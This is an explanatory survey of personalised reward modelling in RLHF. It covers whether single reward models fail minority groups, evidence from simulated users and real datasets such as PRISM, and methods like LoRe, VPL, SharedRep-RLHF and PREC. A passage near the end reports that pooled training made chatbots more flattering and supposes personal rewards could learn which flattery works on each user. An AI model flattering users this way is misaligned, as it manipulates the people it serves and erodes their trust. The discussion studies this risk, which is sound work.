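Everyone prefers the clearer chime to the plain one, but the single reward model ranks the plain one higher because users disagree about dogs. The bark and the howl each beat the chimes 75% of the time, although the howl is three times as dog-like. Dog-likeness alone can't explain this, because a weight that fits the bark's wins would predict too many for the howl. The bark and the howl are equally muffled, so the model fits the data better by giving clarity a weight of −0.35. The comparison between the two chimes barely affects the fit because their features differ so little.

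The same failure occurs with many other loss functions, and according to Halpern and colleagues, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) extends this result to richer reward models than weighted sums. The two features in this example cover everything the users care about. A separate weighted sum of them for each group would rank the clearer chime above the plain one for everybody.

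## When does a single reward model fail minority groups in experiments?

The MaxMin-RLHF theorem guarantees that a single reward leaves someone worse off when groups differ, but the loss could be tiny. Researchers have measured large losses among artificial users and mostly small ones among real people. Real people may disagree less, or the choices researchers collect from them may not reveal the disagreement.

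### Artificial groups with opposite wishes

Chakraborty and colleagues built two groups of annotators by giving GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, different instructions for choosing between chatbot replies. In group P1A, it chose the reply that an elementary school student could easily understand. In group P1B, it chose the reply that only a PhD student in the field could understand. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The researchers mixed the groups in different ratios and fitted one reward model to each mixture:

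| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

Accuracy for the minority fell by 28 points in total, 22 of them by the time the ratio of majority to minority data reached 2:1. This fits the Bradley-Terry model. Once the majority supplies more than half of the data, adding more majority data widens the reward gap between two disputed replies but doesn't change which one scores higher, and accuracy depends only on which one scores higher. A minority that supplies a third of the data can therefore fare nearly as badly as one that supplies an eleventh.

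With groups of equal size, the model correctly predicted about two thirds of each group's choices. If the groups had judged the same pairs and always disagreed, every correct prediction for one group would have been wrong for the other, and the model could not have been right more than half the time for both. So either the groups agreed about many pairs despite their opposite instructions, or they judged different pairs.

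The last column weights both groups equally, which a developer would not normally do. On test data with the same 10:1 mixture as the training data, the model's accuracy would be 68.9%, slightly higher than with equal groups. A developer who saw only this figure could not tell that the model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than chance.

The researchers also trained policies on these rewards and on rewards for two more pairs of groups. In one pair, the majority wanted concise replies and the minority wanted very informative ones. In the other, the majority wanted a friendly, humorous tone and the minority wanted an unfriendly one. GPT-4 then judged how often each policy's reply suited the minority better than a reply from the starting model:

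| Majority to minority | Minority wants expert-level replies | Minority wants informative replies | Minority wants unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| 2:1 | 44.0% | 51.7% | 48.9% |
| 6:1 | 48.0% | 49.4% | 46.7% |
| 10:1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

A win rate below 50% means the minority would have been better off with the untrained policy. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points and is weak evidence on its own. However, all three minorities started above 50% and ended below it, while the three majorities were still at 54% to 56% at a ratio of 10:1.

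### A minority that wanted shorter film reviews

A single reward model can fail a minority even when the minority's wishes are compatible with the majority's. In another test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to write film reviews. A sentiment classifier made 80% of the choices, always picking the more positive review, and a simulated minority made the other 20%, always picking the shorter one. The trained model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

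Nothing prevents a review from being both positive and short, and the researchers' own maxmin method produced reviews of this kind. The majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment. We can work out roughly what the pooled choices would teach a reward model:

- If two reviews are equally positive, the minority always picks the shorter one and the majority picks it half the time, so it gets 60% of the choices. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41.
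- If two reviews are equally long, the majority always picks the more positive one and the minority picks it half the time, so it gets 90% of the choices. This corresponds to a gap of 2.20.

The pooled reward should therefore contain some preference for brevity, but a policy can earn more by adding praise, even if that makes the review longer. The minority's preference was in the data, but its small weight may have been enough to make the policy ignore it. The test used only one ratio, so we can't tell from it how large the minority would have to be before the reviews became shorter.

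### How often real people disagree

To find out whether real users are this divided, researchers need several people to judge the same pair of responses, and a record of who chose what. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares three datasets that record which annotator made each choice. Only Reddit TL;DR has human annotators, who chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. P-SOUPS, which Chakraborty and colleagues also used for their groups, simulates users with opposite wishes. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models serve as the users.

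| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | How often each user agrees with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The five people disagreed about nearly half of the pairs, but none of them was a minority who usually opposed the others. A single reward model also predicted their choices about as well as personal ones did. Five people who annotated many summaries don't represent users in general, and people may share a standard for summarising posts. Still, the result shows that a single reward model doesn't necessarily fail when people disagree often.

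Much of the disagreement could be noise. Suppose the five annotators had identical tastes, but 43% of the pairs were so close that each annotator picked at random. Five random picks split three to two in 62.5% of cases and four to one in another 31%. If each annotator also made a mistake on one in thirty of the remaining pairs, the five would disagree about 49% of all pairs and split three to two on 27%, just as in the table. Identical tastes could therefore produce these percentages, though this doesn't prove that the annotators' tastes were identical. The calculation assumes that all five judged every pair.

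Repeating questions would help to separate noise from taste, as it does for indifference. The TL;DR data have no repeated questions, so Dong and colleagues could only suggest that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9, where 1 is perfect. They argue that people's own consistency limits how much personal rewards can improve on a pooled one, which leaves little room for improvement if annotators already agree with the majority more than 80% of the time.

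A single reward model has more room to fail on Personal-LLM, where one of the eight users agrees with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled reward model failed to learn this user's preferences, while a separate reward model learned them well. However, this "user" is itself a reward model, so its choices don't vary with fatigue or change over time as a person's can.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, looked for groups among more of the TL;DR annotators. They learned a list of numbers for each of 21 people, divided the people into two clusters, and fitted a reward model to each. The cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for one model fitted to everyone. All three are close to guessing, and the paper gives no error bars. The models learned too little about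 what makes a good summary to tell us much about how people differ.

The evidence that the clusters exist is also weak. When each person's list had eight numbers, the similarities the paper highlights ranged from −0.88 to 0.80, where 1 means two people's lists point the same way and −1 means they point in opposite directions. But 21 people form 210 pairs, so we would expect random lists to produce about one pair above 0.80 and one below −0.80. With 16 numbers per list, the highlighted similarities ranged only from −0.38 to 0.45, which random lists would easily exceed. Shashidhar and colleagues describe their work as preliminary.

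### Null results from larger groups of people

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the PRISM dataset, a broader source of real choices. The dataset contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, each linked to the rater's profile. Participants wrote their own prompts, rated up to four replies from different language models, and continued with the one they liked best. Two people therefore rarely judged the same pair of replies, so we can't count how often they disagree. But we can test whether a person's earlier choices predict their later ones better than everyone else's choices do.

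In *PEBS* (2026), a single reward model trained on 1,113 PRISM participants did only moderately well, predicting 64.0% of the choices of 278 others. If differences in taste between people caused most of its mistakes, personal rewards should do much better.

Eldagla and colleagues tested this on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a dataset with 15,000 participants in five countries. They modeled each person's reward with a common part and a personal part. Removing the personal part changed accuracy on Community Alignment by 0.07 percentage points, well within the margin of error. On both datasets, a reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a reward fitted to someone else. The common part improved on the reward model they started from, by about 3 points on Community Alignment, and worked equally well for people whose choices were not used to fit it.

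A null result like this could mean the method could not detect personal tastes. To check, the researchers planted a preference in the PRISM data, dividing users into two groups with opposite wishes. With no more choices per person than before, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. In this test, personal rewards reached 88% and a common reward reached 57%. So if PRISM's participants had been as sharply divided as the planted groups, along features the model could represent, the method would probably have found it.

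The features in both tests came from an existing single reward model, and Barreto and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a model can lose exactly the features on which people disagree. The planted preferences used features that the model still had, so the check can't rule out this loss. Eldagla and colleagues also caution that they could have missed weaker preferences or preferences that take a different form.

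The way researchers collect choices can also hide disagreement. PRISM's researchers told the language models to keep replies under 50 words so that length wouldn't influence the ratings. This makes sense for many purposes, but it gives people who disagree about brevity, like the groups in the film-review test, little chance to show it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the 2025 paper that introduced Community Alignment, argues more generally that models can't learn some preferences from data collected with existing methods.

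According to *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), earlier comparisons had mixed results. Shenfeld and colleagues and the developers of a method called LoRe reported gains from personal rewards, while Rezk and colleagues found that methods without personalisation often did as well or better. Eldagla and colleagues have since found an error in LoRe's published code, which formatted every rejected reply as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, but left the chosen reply as ordinary text. A model could reach about 98% accuracy by detecting the brackets. After they fixed the error, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe had started from.

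### Asking people about the trained policy

A small difference in reward accuracy can become a large one once a policy has trained on the reward, as it did in Kalra and colleagues' simulated kitchen. Kirk and colleagues therefore tested trained policies on real people. They invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later and had each talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was Llama 3.1, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model after training on everyone's PRISM choices, and the third had also learned a personal adjustment for each participant. The fourth received a written description of the participant.

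| Chatbot | First reply chosen as the best of four | Rating compared with the original model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with personal adjustments | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on pooled choices provided about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personal adjustment added a statistically significant 1.5 points. Its advantage in first replies was borderline significant, and the difference between pooled and personal training was not significant when participants ranked the chatbots after a full conversation.

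Pooled training taught the model, in part, a taste that most participants seem to share. The trained chatbots wrote longer replies and flattered people more, and participants tended to rate longer and more flattering replies higher. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model lost more of its advantage than the personal one did. Personal training may therefore have taught the model something about individuals that the raw ratings understate. An average gain of 1.5 points could also come from a large benefit to a few unusual people and none to the rest.

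The study also had participants both rate and rank the same four conversations, which gives a rough measure of noise. The two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time. Excluding ties, a person's ratings and rankings agreed on about 79% of pairs, so even a perfect model of someone's ratings would get about a fifth of their ranked pairs wrong. People may still have lasting preferences, since 92% of those shown the description of good AI behaviour they had written two years earlier agreed that it still reflected what they wanted.

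### Demographic groups are not preference groups

So far, "minority" has meant people with unusual preferences. Developers more often have records of age, gender or education than of preferences, but members of one demographic group may want quite different things. A reward model could serve women and men equally well on average and still fail everyone who wants expert-level answers.

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) examined demographic groups in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained a language model directly on pooled choices, then measured how much more likely the model was to produce the reply a person preferred than the one they rejected. In both datasets, this margin tended to be smaller for education groups with few members. Since small groups contribute few comparisons, their low margins barely affected the overall average.

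The gap in margins does not show how much accuracy these people lost, if any, because a smaller margin can still favour the right reply. Imai and colleagues used 425 test examples per dataset, so the smallest groups have few examples and unreliable averages. Members of a small group may also disagree with each other, and then a reward fitted to that group would not help them much.

Demographic facts were a poor substitute for choices in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. Chatbots given only facts such as a participant's age, gender and employment status received an average rating of 52. Chatbots also given a summary of the person's past choices and stated wishes averaged 59, and those trained on the person's choices averaged 65. The first two groups wrote shorter replies, which explains much of their low ratings, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the information.

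### Which conditions produce the failure

| Condition | Simulated users | Real people | How researchers measured the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed preferences on the same choices | Large losses | Frequent disagreement, but no clear loss | Reward accuracy for both, policy behaviour for simulated users |
| A small minority | Losses grow as the minority shrinks | Lower margins for some small education groups | Reward accuracy and policy behaviour for simulated users, policy margins for real people |
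| Many choices per person | Personal rewards become accurate | Little or no gain over one reward | Mostly reward accuracy |
| A feature that identifies the group | Not varied | Possible explanation for the success of pooled training | Policy behaviour |

A single reward model fails minority groups mainly when users have opposed preferences. In Eldagla and colleagues' artificial population, users wanted opposite things in 37% of pairs. One common reward predicted 52% of choices, while personal rewards predicted 91%. Nobody has yet found a comparable gap in these datasets of real people. Evidence for the effect of the minority's share also comes from simulations, the only experiments in which researchers changed the mix of users while keeping the preferences fixed.

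The number of choices per person limits what an experiment can detect. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports an average of six conversations per PRISM user after filtering, compared with about 3,750 labelled pairs for each of 40 TL;DR annotators. With little data, personal rewards can even lower accuracy, which fell by 1.2 points when Eldagla and colleagues adapted their model to new users of Community Alignment with five choices each. But scarce data can't explain every null result. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain among the 37 users with at least 250 pairs each, and Dong and colleagues found little gain among the TL;DR annotators who had judged the most pairs.

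A single reward model can serve people with different tastes if the input distinguishes them. For example, if schoolchildren ask about fractions and doctoral students ask about topology, the model can learn to favor simple answers on fractions and advanced ones on topology without knowing who is asking. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training may have benefited from this, because people with different preferences tend to ask different things. This doesn't help when a child and a doctoral student ask the same question. None of these experiments varied how well the prompt identified the group, so the size of this effect is unknown.

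Simulated users may also misrepresent how much real people disagree. Kirk and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to play each of their participants. Its overall ranking of the four chatbots nearly matched the participants' ranking, but when it read a participant's conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The simulated participants were also much more alike than the real ones. A language model left to play ordinary users may therefore understate disagreement, while one given opposite instructions for each group, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests, can exaggerate it.

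## Can a shared space with separate rewards serve users better?

When simulated users want opposite things, a single reward model may predict their choices only slightly better than guessing. An alternative is to share one feature space across all users and fit a separate reward for each person or group. This has produced large gains in simulations, but much smaller and less certain gains with real people.

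The shared features stay fixed, so if a new user's reward is a weighted sum of 8 features, only 8 weights need to be fitted. A small reward network with 128 inputs and two layers of 128 units has about 33,000 weights.

Even 8 weights can be too many to learn from a new user's first few choices. A choice between two behaviours gives information about the weights in only one direction, the difference between the behaviours' features. After five choices, at least three of the eight directions remain untested, and the designer has to fill them in with an assumption. If that assumption is the population's average, the user gets other people's preferences in those directions.

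The estimate is rough even in a direction the choices cover. If Anna's reward gap between a bark and a chime is 2, an estimate from ten choices between them would have a standard error of about 1. Reducing the error to 0.2 would take about 240 choices. Ten are usually enough to show that Anna prefers barks, but not how much of something else she would give up for them. If the space lacks a feature, as it lacked loudness for the light sleeper, collecting more choices from the user can't make up for it.

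### Mixing shared reward components

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) borrows an idea from recommender systems. Rewards can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each behaviour. With 1,000 users and 5,000 behaviours, the table has five million entries, and each user's choices give evidence about only a few of them. But if the table is low-rank, with every row a mixture of the same eight rows, 48,000 numbers are enough to fill it: eight weights for each user and eight scores for each behaviour.

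A chatbot can give far too many replies for each to have its own column. LoRe therefore uses a function, R, that computes a few scores for any reply. These scores are the shared features, and user i's reward is w_i · R(x). The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The method has three steps:

1. Collect choices from many users, with a record of who made each one.
2. Fit R and all the users' weights together, by minimising

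   Σ over users i (1/n_i) Σ over i's choices log(1 + exp(−w_i · (R(chosen) − R(rejected))))

   where n_i is the number of choices user i made.
3. For a new user, keep R fixed and fit only the weights to that user's choices.

Dividing by n_i gives each user the same influence on R, even if one answers nine times as often as another. But a group that makes up 1% of users still has only 1% of the influence.

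The restriction on the weights limits which users the method can serve. Suppose one shared score gives the bark 2 and the chime 0, and a second gives the bark 0 and the chime 2. Anna, with weights (1,0), has a reward gap of 2 in favour of the bark, and Ben, with weights (0,1), has a gap of 2 in favour of the chime. A user with weights (0.75,0.25) has a gap of 1 in favour of the bark. No user can have a gap larger than 2, so a new user who prefers the bark more strongly than anyone in the training data gets the same reward as Anna. With only one shared score, everyone's weight is 1 and LoRe becomes a single reward model.

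The simplest version of LoRe computes R from the features of a pretrained reward model, which it leaves unchanged. If that model lost the features people disagree about, as Barreto and colleagues' pooled model seems to have done, personal weights can't recover them. Barreto and colleagues' method and Shenfeld and colleagues' method have the same basic structure as LoRe.

A weighted sum can't represent someone who likes a moderate amount of a feature, such as Eva if she likes the bark best. PAL, a 2024 method that Bose and colleagues describe, has a version that gives each user an ideal point z and makes behaviours better the closer they are to it. With one feature, we can write such a reward as

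R(x) = −(Φ(x) − z)² = −Φ(x)² + 2zΦ(x) − z²

If Eva's ideal point is 0, the bark scores 0, the tail-wag at −0.3 scores −0.09 and the chime at 0.44 scores −0.19. The term z² is the same for every behaviour, so it doesn't affect her choices. The rest of the score is a weighted sum with one extra feature, Φ², whose weight is −1 for everybody, so Eva still needs only one personal number. PAL reduces the work further by treating each ideal point as a mixture of a few prototypes.

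### Inferring who the user is

Instead of fitting weights for each new user, a designer can train a network to infer them. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do this with the method that Kalra and colleagues later compared with P3L. In variational preference learning (VPL), an encoder reads a few of a user's choices and computes a normal distribution over a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that describes the user. A second network, the decoder, computes the reward of a behaviour from the behaviour and z together. Training maximises

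average log P(choice given z) − b · KL(distribution of z, standard normal)

The first term is higher when z helps the decoder predict the user's choices. The second penalises descriptions that are far from a standard normal distribution, which makes the decoder more likely to work on a new user's z. The constant b sets the strength of the penalty.

Choices reveal only differences in reward, so the decoder's rewards can have very different scales for different users. This makes it hard to train one policy for all values of z. To fix this, Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the average probability that the user would choose that behaviour over others in the data, in effect a Borda count for one person. They also use the spread of z to pick informative questions, which halved the number of questions needed for the same performance in a simulated robot task.

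The table shows how often reward models built on GPT-2 predicted simulated users' choices:

| Data | Single reward | Distributional preference learning | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Pets, only pairs that divide users | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Chatbot replies, two types of user | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Chatbot replies, four types of user | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

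Poddar and colleagues removed pairs of chatbot replies on which all users agreed or had no clear preference. With two types of user, a model that can't tell them apart is therefore unlikely to do better than chance. The results show that VPL can distinguish a few sharply different types, but its advantage fell from 25 points to 8 when the number of types rose from two to four.

### When the hidden variable carries no information

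The encoder can reduce the penalty in VPL's training objective to zero by giving every user the same standard normal distribution. The decoder can then ignore z and learn a single reward for all users.

Suppose half the users are Annas and half are Bens, and the encoder describes each user with a single number z, which has mean 1 for an Anna, mean −1 for a Ben, and variance 0.1. Knowing z raises the average log-probability of a choice from −0.69 to −0.37, a gain of 0.33. The penalty for this description is 1.20b, so including it improves the objective only if b is below about 0.27. A vaguer description would reduce both the penalty and the gain.

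Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this collapse does happen. With the pets data, the encoder placed the two types of user in separate regions. With the more varied chatbot replies, it put everyone in one region, and VPL became in effect a single reward model. They suggest this happens because noisy choices about complex text make it hard for the encoder to learn a useful z, and because a powerful decoder can explain most choices from the text alone.

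They also devised a test for collapse. For each user, they created an imaginary opposite by swapping the chosen and rejected reply in every pair. A working encoder gave the opposite user a z with the same spread and a mean of the opposite sign. A collapsed encoder gave both users the same z. On the pets data, VPL passed with a language model of 3 billion parameters and failed with one of 8 billion. This fits the idea that powerful decoders encourage collapse, but it compares only two models.

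Kim and Kim build the test into training by adding a loss that is smallest when each user and their imaginary opposite have opposite means. They also change how the networks compute and use z, and they report less collapse and better predictions. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, uses the same kind of loss. Because one encoder for the whole population may describe some people poorly, *VISTA* then brings back the per-user fitting that the encoder was meant to replace. It holds the decoder fixed and adjusts each person's z for 100 steps to fit their answers.

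Poddar and colleagues found separate clusters of users in data of the same kind, so collapse is not inevitable. Kalra and colleagues had a more basic problem with VPL, whose encoder began to output invalid numbers during training in the humanoid and kitchen tasks. Its poor accuracy in the kitchen task may therefore reflect unstable training as much as a limit of the design. A designer can't assume that a model serves individual users just because it has a variable to represent them.

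### Helping a small group with everyone's data

Groups can also have too little data. MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward for each group, then trains one policy to help whichever group is worst off. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, point out that this works badly if the worst-off group is also small, because its reward is learned from few choices. Their method adds a layer of K shared features, trained on everyone's choices, between the language model's own features and the groups' weights.

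They tested it with two scripted groups, whose members the method could identify. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted positive, short ones. In the maths task, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted them brief and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score for each policy, and how often the minority would prefer its output to that of a policy trained on the true rewards:

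| Task and minority share | Score, MaxMin | Score, SharedRep | Score, true rewards | Win rate, MaxMin | Win rate, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.808 | 21.4% | 25.3% |
| Film reviews, 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.808 | 28.3% | 31.8% |
| Maths, 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.415 | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| Maths, 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.415 | 11.4% | 28.9% |

The shared layer helped the minority in all four cases. In a third task, chatbot replies, the minority's win rate rose by only one or two points. On the maths problems, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15% or 20% of the data. Its maths score was lower with a 5% minority (0.137) than with 1%, which suggests results vary between training runs by more than the reported margins of error.

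In the film-review task with a 1% minority, the majority's score also rose, from 0.445 to 0.693. MaxMin-RLHF almost certainly had enough data about the majority, so its lower score more likely came from optimizing the policy for a badly estimated minority reward, which would serve both groups poorly.

The reason sharing helped is less clear. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a bound in which the error in each group's reward shrinks as the whole dataset grows, even if the group's own data doesn't. But with two groups and at least two shared features, one feature can hold the majority's reward and another the minority's. The method can then represent any pair of rewards that separate models could, so the best fit to the data is the same and the bound can't be right in general. The gains probably come from how training proceeds. With only a few passes through the data, the shared layer may learn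 about brevity from the majority's choices sooner than it could from the minority's few choices alone. A stronger guarantee would need fewer shared features than groups, as when eight features serve a thousand people.

### One reward and one policy per cluster

SharedRep-RLHF still gives everyone the same policy. Kim and colleagues' method for walking robots, PREC (preference-based reward clustering), trains one for each cluster of users. Its shared encoder describes each moment of a recording with 128 numbers, and because it never sees a label, users' mistakes cannot distort the features. Each cluster has its own small reward network on top. A recording's reward is the average over its moments, and the probability that a user labels it "good" is the logistic function σ of that average. PREC then repeats two steps eight times:

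1. For each user and cluster, multiply together the probabilities that the cluster's reward assigns to the user's labels, then multiply by a fixed prior weight for the cluster. Assign the user to the cluster with the highest result.
2. Refit each cluster's reward, giving its members' labels a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0.05.

These steps are a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for data from unknown groups. Weak evidence from each label adds up quickly. If one cluster's reward gives each of a user's 50 labels a probability of 0.6 and another's gives each 0.5, the full set of labels is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, times as likely under the first. Kim and colleagues prove that neither step can worsen a shared objective, so its value converges, but they don't prove that the resulting clusters are the right ones.

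The small weight on outsiders, called a leak, affects small clusters most. If 30 users each supply the same number of labels, a cluster of 15 gets about 5% of its training weight from outsiders, a cluster of two gets 41%, and a cluster of one gets 59%. The leak guards against overfitting, but it also pulls a small cluster's reward towards what everyone else wants.

#### How well it grouped users

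All 30 users were simulated. Each had three non-negative weights on desirable qualities such as stable posture, steady direction and energy efficiency, and called a recording good if its weighted score was above 0.5. The users therefore emphasised different qualities, but none disliked a quality that another liked. Their conflict was milder than the one between Anna and Ben.

Kim and colleagues compared PREC's clusters with those of other methods, using 50 labels per user. The silhouette score uses users' true weights to measure how much closer they are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. A score of 1 is ideal, and a negative score means many users are in the wrong cluster.

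| Method | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 5 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Separate reward network for each user, then clustering | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Clustering by which recordings users liked | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Clustering by average true features of liked and disliked recordings | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Clustering by weights fitted to the true features | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
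| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

With two clusters, PREC was barely better than the methods that knew the true features, but with five it scored twice as high as any of them. With five clusters, it also scored about twice as high as the next best method (383 against 187) on a second measure, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. The other methods describe each user first and cluster afterwards, so errors from sparse labels carry over into the clusters. PREC uses the labels of similar users to correct both the descriptions and the clusters.

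#### Pooled, clustered and fully personal rewards

In the main comparison, each user labelled 50 recordings for two of the robots and 100 for the other two. Kim and colleagues measured how well each user's assigned policy satisfied that user's true preferences, then computed the average over all users, the average over the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is unequal. Without label noise, PREC with three or five clusters beat pooled rewards, fully personal rewards and the team's own adaptation of VPL on all three measures. This largely held when noise altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

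A further test with the one-legged Hopper robot varied the number of labels per user. Kim and colleagues report that PREC clearly outperformed both pooled and personal rewards with 10 to 50 labels. With 500, personal rewards had the highest average and geometric mean, so the advantage of clusters depends on labels being scarce. The same test complicates the claim about the worst-off. With few labels, the pooled policy had the highest or nearly the highest satisfaction among the worst-off 30%, but that satisfaction fell sharply as labels increased from 100 to 500.

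Kim and colleagues also removed parts of PREC to see what each contributed. Each cell gives the average satisfaction of all users, then that of the worst-off 30%:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PREC | 0.798 / 0.574 | 0.468 / 0.165 | 0.766 / 0.585 | 0.577 / 0.481 |
| No leak | 0.790 / 0.565 | 0.436 / 0.146 | 0.747 / 0.553 | 0.551 / 0.364 |
| No pretrained shared encoder | 0.784 / 0.545 | 0.417 / 0.141 | 0.643 / 0.510 | 0.512 / 0.425 |
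| Neither | 0.786 / 0.555 | 0.413 / 0.132 | 0.680 / 0.564 | 0.482 / 0.188 |

The full version did best throughout. The shared encoder made a larger difference to the average than the leak did for all four robots. The leak helped the worst-off most on Walker2d, so the pull towards other users' preferences did them no overall harm there. The paper's claim that removing both parts gives the weakest version is wrong for HalfCheetah and Hopper, where removing only the encoder was worse. On Ant, the version with neither part has a reported geometric mean of 0.421 and an ordinary average of 0.413. One of these figures must be wrong, because a geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary average.

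### What separate rewards cost

When the budget for human labels is limited, someone has to decide whose preferences to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a language model guesses most people's choices and humans supply the rest. The paper proves that buying labels to maximise average accuracy can leave one group very poorly represented, even when the budget was large enough to represent that group perfectly. Its method gives priority to people whom the language model predicts badly. In one setting, a label that removes the same amount of error counts about four times as much for a person with an accuracy score of 0.6 as for one with 0.9.

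With real labels for 20% of comparisons, this method closed 75% to 86% of the gap between policies trained only on guesses and those trained only on correct labels. These training experiments used synthetic personas, so it is not yet clear whether the method can find the real people whom a language model misjudges.

Unlike a pooled reward, separate rewards need a record of which choices came from the same person. Poddar and colleagues observe that this record is easy to obtain when annotators answer in batches. But even if it holds no names, the weights fitted to a person's choices are a profile of that person. For a household robot, they may reveal that the person likes dogs, and for a chatbot, they could reveal political or religious views.

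Kim and colleagues consider exoskeletons, whose validation includes risk analysis and clinical evaluation, so PREC lets the developer choose how many policies to train. VPL trains only one policy network, but it behaves differently for every value of z, so testing it for one user doesn't establish that it is safe for another. Bose and colleagues point to earlier work that trains one language model for each shared reward component and combines the models to suit any weights. This limits the training, but each combination can still behave in ways that none of the individual models does.

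**Flattery and entrenchment.** A reward fitted to a person's choices will also reflect that person's weaknesses. Pooled training already made Kirk and colleagues' chatbots more flattering, and a personal reward could capture which flattery works on each user. It could also make an early mistake permanent. If a robot infers from a few choices that the light sleeper wants chimes, and then offers only chimes, it will never collect the choices that would correct it. Occasional questions outside the user's apparent taste would help, but would produce some unwelcome suggestions. These risks are plausible, but the experiments with VPL, SharedRep-RLHF and PREC did not measure them.

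### Which gains involved real people

The gains reported above for VPL, SharedRep-RLHF and PREC came from simulated users. The formatting error in LoRe's code casts doubt on its reported gains, and Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić did not compare CLEA's personal rewards with a pooled one. The most direct evidence that real people benefit is therefore still Kirk and colleagues' test, in which personal adjustments raised ratings by 1.5 points out of 100.

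## If one policy must serve everyone, which compromise should it make?

Accurate personal rewards aren't enough to choose a behaviour that several people have to live with. Suppose Anna and Ben share a living room. Even if the robot can predict exactly what each of them likes, it can make only one sound when it finds the keys. A company has the same problem when it chooses a public default before it knows anything about the user, and so does a manufacturer that can afford regulatory approval for only one version of its product. All three need a welfare rule, which combines many people's satisfaction into a single score for each option.

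When users disagree, a shared policy serves some of them less well than separate policies could, whichever rule the designer picks. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) describe two equally common types of user who prefer opposite responses, each getting 1 from the response they prefer and 0 from the other. Any shared policy yields an average of 1/2, while separate policies would yield 1. They also took people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person. Under a shared policy trained by Nash learning, the worst-served group got about 78% of what it would have got from the best single policy for that group. A policy that could see which groups a person belonged to raised this to about 93%.

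### Three rules and three sounds

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study three rules for choosing one policy. If q_g is group g's share of the population and R_g(x) is the reward it gets from behaviour x, the rules score x as follows:

Average: Σ_g q_g R_g(x)

Maxmin: the smallest R_g(x) of any group

Nash: Π_g R_g(x)^(q_g)

The Nash rule scores a policy by the weighted geometric mean of the groups' rewards. Halving a group's reward lowers the score by the same proportion whether the group started from 10 or from 2, so losing one unit lowers the score more when the group has little. The rule requires positive rewards, and it differs from Nash learning, which does not fit a reward.

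Suppose 70% of users like dog-like sounds, 30% like sounds typical of a device, and the robot can also play a beep that both groups find acceptable:

| Sound | Reward for the 70% | Reward for the 30% | Average | Maxmin | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | 10 | 1 | 7.3 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Chime | 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Beep | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5 | 5.7 |

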